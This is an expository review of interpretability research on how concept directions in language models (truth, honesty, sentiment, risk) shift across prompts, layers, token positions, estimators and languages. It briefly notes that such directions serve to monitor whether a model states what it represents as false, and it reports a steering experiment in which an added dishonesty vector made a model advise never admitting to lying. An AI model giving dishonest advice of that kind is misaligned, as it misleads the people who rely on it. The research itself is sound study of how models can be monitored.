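# Instability of concept directions across prompts, layers and token positions

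## What a concept direction is and how two of them are compared

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal computations along which text with some property, such as honesty, harmfulness or moral wrongness, separates from text without it. Researchers use these directions to monitor a model, for example to check whether it is making a statement that it internally represents as false, and to change its output by shifting its computations either way along the direction. Both uses are simplest if each concept has a single, fixed direction, but often the direction changes. The same procedure may find a different direction when the prompt wording, the layer or the position in the text changes, and a direction found in one setting may not work in another.

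### From text to activations

A language model takes in text, splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It first replaces each input token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds the update to the vector at that position. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into these probabilities.

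*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore has 640 activations, one per token at each layer, rather than a single one. Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on whether the sentence is true, because "France" comes later. Many researchers use activations at the last token because these can draw on the whole input.

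We can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The point's score along any direction in that space is the dot product of the two vectors, which we get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Along a good concept direction, examples that have the concept get higher scores than examples that don't.

### How researchers extract a direction

The procedure starts with two sets of examples that contrast in the concept, say true and false statements. The researcher runs each through the model and saves one activation per example. The simplest estimator is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, write as

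θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call this the de facto standard for directions that researchers mean to add back into a model.

The main alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. In the logistic version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probability that a statement with activation *h* is true is

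p = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here μ is the average activation over the training set, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* so that p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, and the resulting *w* is the direction. The two estimators can give different vectors from the same data.

Every extraction fixes five things, whether or not the researcher gives them much thought:

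- The examples, and with them the label. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount a telling case from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.
- The prompt template, meaning the fixed wording and chat formatting around the content. A bare statement and the same statement after "Is the following correct?" are different templates.
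- The layer.
- The token position. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, append "Yes" or "No" to a question and read at that answer token, so that they can examine both answers and not just the one the model would have given.
- The estimator.

### The linear representation hypothesis and the early truth results

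The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term, and count 447 new papers using it in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses. It looks false because, for example, models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features, which makes it hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only once it specifies a model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset. They also point out that a feature may be decodable from the activations even if the model's later computation doesn't use it.

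*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one possible formal version, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. Subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples should then isolate the target concept, because concepts equally common in both sets cancel out. But if another concept is more common in one set, a share of its vector remains in the result. The extracted direction can therefore change with the examples even if the model's vector for the target concept stays the same.

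Results from 2022 and 2023 made truth and honesty the standard test cases. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without labels. They answered each yes/no question both ways and read the activation of each version. To remove the effect of the words themselves, they subtracted the "Yes" average from the "Yes" activations and the "No" average from the "No" activations. Then they searched for a direction that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with one close to 0. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the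 direction did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

Accuracy also varied about half as much between prompt wordings as it did for the models' outputs. This is limited evidence that the direction is stable, because Burns and colleagues trained on all the prompts for a dataset together and centred the activations separately for each one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent difference left after removing the yes/no wording need not be knowledge, so the method may have found something else.

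Marks and Tegmark tested the LLaMA-2 models on simple, unambiguous statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified the vocabulary statements as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, which is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than a feature of number sentences. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted.

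Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended the approach to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other concepts. They distinguish truthfulness, which means that a model's assertions match the facts, from honesty, which means that its assertions match its internal beliefs. For truthfulness, they place each example in a template that asks how much of the concept is present, and read the last token. For honesty, they contrast a prompt that calls for honesty with a reference prompt, and read every token of the response. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, directions from three sources of examples averaged 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7% accuracy, compared with 32.3% for standard scoring of the models' outputs. Zou and colleagues took the similar scores to demonstrate that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness.

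These studies and the later ones fix the five choices quite differently:

| Study | Contrast | Prompt | Layer | Token position | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | One question answered both ways | About nine templates per dataset | Last | Last token | Consistency search without labels |
| Marks and Tegmark | True and false statements | Bare statement | 15, in the 13-billion-parameter model | Closing punctuation | Difference of means, among others |
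| Zou and colleagues, truthfulness | Answers of varying truthfulness | Question about the amount of truthfulness | Best on a few labelled examples | Last token of the template | Main axis of variation among paired differences |
| Poulis and colleagues | True and false statements and equations | Bare, or with an instruction to judge | Every layer | Last token | Logistic probe |
| Lampinen and colleagues | One question answered both ways | Chat format, with and without an instruction to answer in reverse | Best on held-out questions | The "Yes" or "No" token | Logistic probe |
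| Kocielnik and colleagues | Risk-seeking and risk-averse text or choices | Instructions, descriptions or task boards | Middle band | Last prompt token | Mostly difference of means |

When two of these studies disagree about "the truth direction", the disagreement could come from any column.

### Comparing two directions

Poulis and colleagues use two kinds of comparison, and most of the field does the same. One is geometric. The cosine similarity of directions *u* and *v* is

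cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Length plays no part.

Whether a cosine counts as low depends on the number of dimensions. If two directions are drawn at random from a space of *d* dimensions, their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations above the random average, but the angle between the two directions is still about 84 degrees. Two directions can thus be much more similar than chance predicts and still be nearly perpendicular. Unrelated vectors have a cosine near 0 by default, and Lee and colleagues note that this weakened an earlier argument that treated perpendicular concept vectors as a sign of meaningful structure.

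The random baseline is probably too lenient as well, because it treats all directions as equally likely, whereas real activations vary much more along some axes than others. In the data of Poulis and colleagues, two directions captured about 34% of the variance in activations on average, where an even spread over 4,096 dimensions would give 0.05%. Directions for two unrelated concepts can both lie partly along the same few high-variance axes, which makes them more similar than random vectors would be.

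The other comparison is functional: take a direction from one setting, apply it in another and see whether it still sorts the examples. Researchers call this transfer. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a plain reading in terms of pairs. Score every example along the direction, pair each positive example with each negative one, and compute

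AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × ties) / (all pairs)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 0 means that the direction separates the classes perfectly but ranks them backwards. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it does not change if a new prompt adds the same amount to every score, although that shift can sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

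The two comparisons can disagree, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose that true statements sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). Projecting onto the direction (1, 0) gives only the first coordinate, and projecting onto (0, 1) gives only the second. Both directions classify the statements perfectly, although their cosine is 0. In a new context, true statements sit at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The third row of the table adds the difference of means from the original context, which points along (1, 1).

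| Direction | Original scores (true, false) | Original AUROC | New scores (true, false) | New AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2, −2 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |

No test on the original data could have distinguished the first two directions. Three similar scores on TruthfulQA therefore don't establish one consistent concept, because directions with nothing in common can be equally accurate. Reversals like the one in the second row also occur in practice. Poulis and colleagues applied early-layer probes trained on plain statements to negated ones and found an AUROC near 0.

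In the same example, a researcher who recomputes the difference of means in the new context gets a vector along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the old one. Yet (1, 0) works perfectly in both contexts. A low cosine between two separately estimated directions therefore does not show that the model represents truth in a completely different way in each context, because a third direction may work in both.

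### Steering, and the claim that one representation serves both words and deeds

Cosine and AUROC concern what a researcher can read from activations. To test whether a direction affects what the model does, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, and observe the output. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, extracted a dishonesty direction from Mistral-7B-Instruct and added it at layer 15, at every token position. When asked whether to admit to a boss that one had taken credit for a colleague's work, the unmodified model answered yes, while the steered model answered no and advised never admitting to lying. Steering had the same kind of effect on all 20 test questions. Adding a large enough vector in any direction may disturb a model's output,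 so careful studies include controls. Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, compare each effect with those of eight random directions of matched size.

Steering has made it possible to test an assumption behind much of the work on the character and values of language models. Asking a model how cautious or honest it is takes much less work than observing it in many tasks. The answer is a self-report, meaning the model's description of its own traits, values or likely conduct. Using self-reports as a guide to behaviour, meaning what the model chooses or does in a task, assumes that one disposition underlies both, as Kocielnik and colleagues put it. In terms of activations, this becomes the shared-representation claim, which holds that the model uses one internal representation of a value both when it describes itself and when it acts.

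Researchers can test whether self-report and behaviour share a representation by extracting a direction from each, then comparing the two directions or steering with them. However, a questionnaire item and a task prompt differ in content, template and usually the token position where the researcher reads the activations. If directions for a single concept already shift when only the wording changes, a low cosine between the self-report and behaviour directions is weak evidence for two separate representations. Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because both directions might be tracking some other feature that the two prompts share. A cosine of 0.1 between self-report and behaviour would count heavily against a shared representation if two questionnaires on the same trait gave 0.9, but hardly at all if they gave 0.15.

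## How much two estimates of the same direction differ

If a researcher extracts an honesty direction twice, with the same prompt, layer, token position and estimator but different example sentences, the two vectors will differ because each comes from a finite sample. Any comparison between contexts has to allow for this sampling variation.

### Split-half agreement

Split-half agreement is the cosine similarity of two estimates made from separate halves of the same data. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured it for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Their procedure runs as follows:

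1. Set aside ten topics and use them only to choose a layer.
2. Divide the other fifteen topics at random into groups of seven and eight, which gives 28 and 32 pairs.
3. In each group, compute the difference of means between the pleased and the annoyed messages.
4. Take the cosine of the two resulting directions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 random divisions and average the cosines.

All four pairs on a topic stay in the same half. If they were split, both halves could contain the same topic-specific wording, which would inflate the agreement between the two estimates. The table gives the ranges across four models for messages by native writers, using activations from the last token.

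| Language | Split-half agreement | Accuracy of a probe at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 63–74% |

In the model with the lowest Yoruba agreement, the 95% interval for that agreement runs from −0.100 to 0.302, so the two halves may have produced unrelated directions. But a probe at that layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, against 50% for guessing. Good classification is therefore poor evidence that a second sample would give the same direction. Said and colleagues don't claim to know why Yoruba does worse. The models' tokenizers split Yoruba words into more pieces, but the models were also trained on different amounts of each language.

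Two estimates of the same direction differ much less when they are computed from more data. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 stories for each concept in 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness. They then computed differences of means from samples of various sizes.

| Stories per side | Cosine between two independent estimates | Median AUROC on new stories |
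|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 | not reported |

A simple model of sampling error accounts for most of this. Let *m* be the difference of means that unlimited data would give, and let s² be the total variance of a single pair's difference around *m*. An average over *n* pairs then equals *m* plus an error whose squared length is about s²/n. In thousands of dimensions, the errors of two independent samples are usually close to perpendicular to each other and to *m*, so

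cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²/n) = n / (n + k), with k = s² / ‖m‖²

The cosines at eight stories imply that *k* is between 9 and 12.5. With those values, the formula gives 0.91–0.93 at 128 stories, which matches the measurement, and about 0.98 at 500, slightly below the measured value. The number of examples a study needs depends on *k*, so a sample large enough for one concept or language may be far too small for another.

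High agreement doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the intended concept. When Said and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of the Yoruba messages, the layer with the highest agreement in the model AfroLlama scored 0.943. But that layer's sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction separating long messages from short ones, so the estimates from both halves reflected message length. For their main results, the researchers accepted only layers where this absolute cosine was below 0.15.

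### Why a probe's weights differ from the difference of means

Changing the estimator can change a direction much more than changing the sample. A difference of means points from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. A probe is trained only to separate the classes, and it can do this better by also using dimensions that carry no information about the concept.

Suppose an activation has two entries, *y* + ε and ε, where the concept *y* is +1 or −1 and ε is noise from an unrelated property of the text. The difference of means is (2, 0), because the second entry has the same average in both classes. But the best weights for recovering *y* are (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise. The cosine between these two directions is 0.71. If the second entry is ε/10 instead, the best weights become (1, −10) and the cosine falls to 0.10, even though the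 concept hasn't changed.

Multiplying the probe's weight vector *w* by the covariance matrix of the activations recovers the direction of the difference between the classes. The product, called the activation pattern, shows how strongly each dimension varies with the probe's score. In both versions of the example, the pattern points along (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the weight vector, activation pattern and difference of means for 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks at three layers in each of two models. They copied each activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and the probe predicts whether that run gives the right answer. The median cosine between the weight vector and the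 activation pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the cosine between the activation pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both.

The probe weights were also less reproducible than the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the least similar pair of versions. The median cosine was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means. These figures overstate the agreement between independent estimates, since any two versions share three quarters of their training questions. Said and colleagues compared estimates from separate halves of the data and found lower agreement for probe weights than for differences of means in all 23 combinations of model, language and reading method that they could compare. For English in the smallest Gemma model,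 agreement was 0.516 for the weights and 0.858 for the means. They had chosen the layers to maximise the agreement of the means, which may exaggerate the gap.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, an earlier comparison, shows the same split on a value-related concept. It uses pairs of sentences from an ethics dataset in which one situation is more pleasant than the other. For example, forgetting a virus-proof mask on a visit to a pet store is more pleasant than forgetting it on a visit to a nursing home. The paper tests six ways of extracting a direction from Llama-2-7b-chat, including subtracting the activation for "Hate" from that for "Love". At layer 15, most of the directions had high cosines with one another, but the logistic regression direction had a low cosine with all of them. It was the best classifier, at about 83% accuracy against 78% for "Love" minus "Hate",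 but it steered significantly worse than the other methods in later layers. Removing it from the activations had no visible effect on how well a new classifier could recover the label, whereas removing the difference of means had a large effect.

The post attributes the weak steering to spurious correlations that help a classifier but don't affect the output. That may be right, but noise cancellation would also produce a good classifier whose direction differs from the others, even without spurious correlations in the data.

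### The best direction for detecting is rarely the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested what the gap between estimators means in practice. They built a continuous series of directions between the two types:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction adjusts more for correlated noise, as the weights (1, −1) did above. The researchers scored every direction by its AUROC as a probe and by its steering effect. They compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

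For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 at the main layer, while the difference of means reached 0.60–0.89. The directions that steered best were much closer to the difference of means. On truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the model's preference for the true answer 21–64% as far as the difference of means did.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay further toward the difference of means than the best probing directions. In 55 of those 59, the two sets didn't overlap even when they included every direction within one standard error of the best. The probes read different texts from the ones used for steering, but the result held in all six combinations of model and concept when the texts matched. Exactly where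 steering works best is less clear. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series beat the difference of means by 27–56%, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in two of the three models. The directions in the series also come from a formula, and the weights of a trained probe can behave differently.

The directions near the probe end had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the difference of means, fairly close to the values that Mehrafarin and Konstas found. So if one group publishes a probe direction for truth and another publishes a difference of means, we should expect a cosine of roughly 0.3 between them, even if both used the same prompt, layer and token position.

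### Changing the labels

Changing the definition of a concept can also change its direction. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by keeping the activations fixed and changing only which statements count as true. They used sixteen models and statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, the data included two borderline kinds, synthetic statements that use invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and fictional statements from known stories (Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean).

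Researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then moved one borderline kind of statement into the true class, retrained the probe, and measured how far its direction had rotated and how many statements the two probes classified differently. Counting synthetic statements as true caused the largest rotations, often close to 90 degrees for word definitions. As a control, the researchers did the same with random vectors that had the mean and variance of real activations.

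| Domain | Flips after relabelling synthetic statements | Flips after relabelling random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Medical treatments | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 7.3% |

For cities, then, the synthetic statements did little more than random vectors. Fictional statements flipped fewer than 10% of predictions in every domain.

Dies and colleagues interpret the large shifts as real weaknesses in how the models represent truth, and suggest that stability depends on how familiar a model is with the content. The most extreme case may have a simpler explanation. The word-definition set contains 3,500 synthetic statements and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class consists of invented words, and a probe trained on it may well learn to detect something other than truth. In the city and medical sets, synthetic statements make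 up only 39% and 25% of the enlarged class. Under either explanation, the rotation came entirely from the researchers' labels, since the models' activations never changed. Two studies that define "true" differently could therefore find a similar gap.

### Reading a cosine between two contexts

To isolate the effect of a context, a researcher should use the same estimator and the same labels in both contexts, then compare the cosine between them with the split-half agreement within each. Said and colleagues give a formula for the cosine to expect if the two contexts share one direction and only sampling error separates the estimates:

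expected cosine = √(g(r₁) × g(r₂)), with g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the split-half agreements in the two contexts. The function *g* corrects for estimating each direction from only half the data. It follows from the earlier approximation, in which doubling the sample turns n/(n + k) into 2n/(2n + k).

They applied the formula to directions from native writing and from translated versions. The three cases below use last-token activations from two of the Gemma models.

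| Native writing compared with | Split-half agreement in each | Expected cosine | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation from English, Yoruba | 0.101 and 0.019 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| Machine translation from English, Hausa | 0.762 and 0.633 | 0.819 | 0.576 |
| Native text translated into English and back, Hausa | 0.762 and 0.734 | 0.856 | 0.926 |

The Yoruba cosine of 0.058 is weak evidence that the two directions differ, because the estimates are so noisy that a single shared direction would be expected to give only 0.082. The Hausa cosine for machine translation is about ten times higher, but it is better evidence of a real difference because it falls 0.243 below its expected value (95% interval for the shortfall: 0.039 to 0.447).

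The formula assumes that the sampling errors in the two contexts are independent, and the last row shows a case where they are not. Texts translated into English and back derive from the native sentences and share their peculiarities, so the observed cosine can exceed the expected one, as it did in all fifteen such comparisons. The same problem arises whenever a researcher puts identical examples into two prompt templates. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, including bare text and an assistant's reply, and found average cosines of 0.918–0.972 in Qwen3-8B. Because the stories were identical, sampling error explains very little of the difference between these cosines and 1. The format changed the directions by roughly 14 to 23 degrees. This shift is small, but averaging over most of each story's tokens may have hidden larger shifts at single positions.

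Two directions may steer a model similarly even when their cosine is well below its expected value. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt, using datasets about the behaviour and personality of assistant models. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Success depended more on the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, which is also when estimates from two halves of a dataset agree.

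## Comparisons across layers

Activations have the same number of entries at every layer of a model, so researchers can compute the cosine between concept directions from two layers, just as they can for directions from two prompts. The cosine is usually low, even between layers where the concept is easy to detect. A low value is hard to interpret because several quite different processes inside the model would produce one.

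### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment, formality and moral valence, in each of 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, language models wrote about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence expressing the concept and the other meant to lack it. Henry computed the difference of means at every layer, using the last token.

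To decide where a concept begins to form and where it has formed, Henry relied on a method from a companion paper, which Henry (2026) presents in *The Concept Allocation Zone*. The method scores how well each layer separates the two classes:

S = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ / √(½(v⁺ + v⁻))

Here v⁺ and v⁻ are the total variances of the activations within each class. The score often has several peaks across layers. Each region consists of a peak and the layers around it, down to the low point on either side, and the regions together cover the whole network. Henry then took the cosine between the directions at a region's first and last layers, and averaged the cosines when a concept had more than one region.

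Across the 493 pairs, the mean cosine was 0.285 and the median was 0.292. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the directions did not stay close to where they started in any model.

Sampling error explains little of this at the layers where the classes separate best, since split-half agreement there averaged 0.970 across seven models. Henry points out that this comparison makes the result look stronger than it should, because estimates from a region's first layer are noisier and the study did not measure their agreement. Under the formula of Said and colleagues, if the last-layer direction has an agreement of 0.970, the first-layer direction would need an agreement of about 0.04 for noise alone to lower the expected cosine to 0.285. With an agreement of 0.5, the expected cosine would still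 be 0.81. Noise could therefore account for the whole gap only if most first-layer estimates were close to random.

In one family of models, noise is a serious problem even at the peak, where split-half agreement for Gemma-2-2b was only 0.760. Henry reports that fitting the same sampling curve, n/(n + k), gives a median *k* of about 49 for this model and 3.3 for GPT-2. Gemma-2-2b would thus need roughly fifteen times as many sentence pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction.

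The mean of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the network into regions. Regions that span more layers have lower cosines (the correlation is −0.53), so different settings would change the mean without any change in the models. In 113 of the 493 pairs, a single region covers the whole network, so the comparison is between the first layer and the last. Henry also took the absolute value of every cosine, so a completely reversed direction would count as unchanged. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends less on the regions. Its average corresponds to a cosine of 0.62, or a turn of about 52 degrees from one layer to the next.

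In Henry's tests, extracting a direction after it had settled helped only because the layer was later. Henry removed directions from the activations and measured how much of the separation between the classes survived at the final layer. Removing them just after each region worked better than removing them at the peaks in 341 of the 493 pairs. But when Henry compared the layers just after each region with layers at similar depth, chosen without regard to settling, the layers after the region did better in 263 of 493 pairs, which is no better than chance. Part of the benefit of later layers may be mechanical, since a late removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what was removed.

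Even "settled" directions still change at the next layer. Among the 598 regions that end before the final layer, the direction at the region's end had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, which corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees.

### Three reasons for a low cosine between layers

A concept's direction may differ between two layers because the whole space is rotated, including the directions for all other concepts, even though the model represents the concept in the same way at both layers. The model may also not have finished computing the concept at the earlier layer, so that the direction extracted there is mostly noise or an intermediate result. Or the earlier direction may track a cue that happens to correlate with the concept in the researcher's examples, while the later direction tracks the concept itself.

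All three would lower the cosine between layers, but they predict different results within a layer. The table applies to a refitted probe, which is one trained anew at each layer.

| Explanation | Early probe on examples like its training set | Early probe on examples where cue and concept disagree | Cosines between concepts at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frame turns | As accurate as later | As accurate as later | Stay the same |
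| The concept is unfinished | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | May change |
| A cue comes first | Accurate | Fails or ranks backwards | May change |

The predictions for a turning frame follow from a property of rotations. Suppose that a layer multiplies every activation by the same rotation matrix *R*. A concept direction *d* then becomes *Rd*, and the cosine between *d* and *Rd* can take any value. But rotations preserve dot products:

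(*Ru*) · (*Rv*) = *u* · *v*

If the representation space is rotated between layers, the angle between any two concept directions stays the same, and a refitted probe classifies exactly as well. If later layers read from the rotated coordinates, only the concept's coordinates have changed. A low cosine between layers therefore does not by itself show that the concept has changed.

### Evidence that the frame turns

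Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured such a turn directly. He trained nine small models, five of them usable, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. For each step from one layer to the next, he fitted a single rotation to the activations of about 250,000 tokens, without using any concept information. This rotation explained 93% of the variation in the concept directions at the next layer, compared with 76% when he assumed that the directions did not change. The turn was about 29 degrees per layer, and one rotation per step worked almost equally well on separate sets of inputs.

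Oskin also gives a reason to expect this. We can approximate a layer's update to an activation *h* by a linear map, so that *h* becomes (*I* + *A*)*h*. Any matrix *A* is the sum of a symmetric part, which stretches the space along fixed axes, and an antisymmetric part, which turns it. Nothing in the training or design of a transformer makes *A* symmetric, and in these models the antisymmetric share of *A* was 0.675–0.687, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix. Training doesn't favour a particular frame either, since models that started from different random seeds represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart.

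A turn of 29 degrees per layer gives neighbouring layers a cosine of 0.87. If each turn were towards a new dimension, orthogonal to all the earlier directions, the cosines would multiply and fall to 0.30 after nine layers. That is close to Henry's mean of 0.285, so rotation of the coordinate frame could produce a figure of that size even if no concept changed.

Rotation probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-2 has the same number of layers and dimensions as Oskin's models, yet in Henry's data the average cosine between its neighbouring layers is only about 0.41, a much larger turn than Oskin's 29 degrees. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different concepts and separately trained models. But in Oskin's own results, the best-fitting rotation captured only 33% of the change in activations from layer 1 to layer 6 and 38% from layer 8 to layer 11, and most of the later content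 was newly written.

Kocielnik and colleagues studied risk-taking in four larger models, with 28 to 34 layers. They built steering directions in nine ways, from sources such as task instructions, the model's own choices and descriptions of personality, and compared each direction with its counterparts at other layers. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 for directions two layers apart and close to the value for random vectors at eight layers apart. This held for every model and every family of methods.

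The exception was a direction called Risk-Persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4–0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. It comes from averaging activations over the model's own responses, while most of the others come from a single token at the end of the prompt. That might be why it is more stable, though Kocielnik and colleagues don't test this.

The relations between directions within a layer changed much less from layer to layer. Kocielnik and colleagues computed the cosines between directions from pairs of methods at each layer, 1,296 values in all. The families of the two methods accounted for 60% of the variation in these values, relative depth for another 4.5% and the model for 0.6%. This is consistent with a turning frame, in which the directions turn together and keep their relations to one another.

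Two details weaken the argument. First, much of the stability comes from pairs that were nearly perpendicular at every depth, such as directions from the model's own choices and directions from personality descriptions. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, so these pairs would look stable whether or not the directions rotated together. Second, the cosines changed within families, where pairs are more informative. They rose over roughly the first half of the network and then levelled off, both among the directions from task instructions and among those that mainly moved self-reports. A pure rotation would have kept them constant. In these models, the directions appear to rotate together while those built from similar material also move closer to each other.

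Whatever its cause, the change in a concept's direction across layers affects how researchers should summarise comparisons over many layers. Kocielnik and colleagues compute the cosine within each layer and then average the results. Averaging each direction over layers first and then taking one cosine gives a result that differs from theirs by a factor of about eight. The change in direction may also affect steering. Henry mentions a small pilot on sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which one fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep layers, while directions extracted separately at each layer had the strongest effect. The pilot covered only one model and one concept, and nobody independently confirmed that the responses stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

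### A truth probe that ranks negated statements backwards

Poulis and colleagues train and test each probe at the same layer, so rotation of the representation space between layers doesn't affect their comparison. Any rotation applies to the training and test statements alike, so a change across layers in how well probes generalize from one set to the other must have another cause.

Their probes for simple city facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", were nearly perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the probes ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", in reverse, with false ones above true ones. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared, and the same kind of probe classified both kinds of statement correctly. A researcher who tested only the simple facts might miss the reversal and conclude that the model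 represents truth from layer 4 onwards.

To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used two components from earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024). A general truth component separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A polarity component separates them one way in plain statements and the opposite way in negated ones. Let *y* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *q* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

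*y* **G** + *y* *q* **P**

where **G** is the general component and **P** the polarity component. For plain statements this equals *y*(**G** + **P**), so a difference of means taken from plain statements points along **G** + **P**. For negated statements it equals *y*(**G** − **P**). If **G** and **P** are perpendicular, the plain direction gives a negated statement the score

*y* (‖**G**‖² − ‖**P**‖²)

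True negated statements therefore get the lower scores whenever **P** is longer than **G**. When the two are equally long, the direction doesn't separate negated statements at all, and when **G** is longer it ranks them correctly. Trained probes only approximate the difference of means, but the measured sizes fit this pattern well:

| Layer | Truth-related variance from polarity component | From general component | Predicted ranking of negated statements |
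|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | None |
| Later middle layers | Fading | Dominant | Correct |

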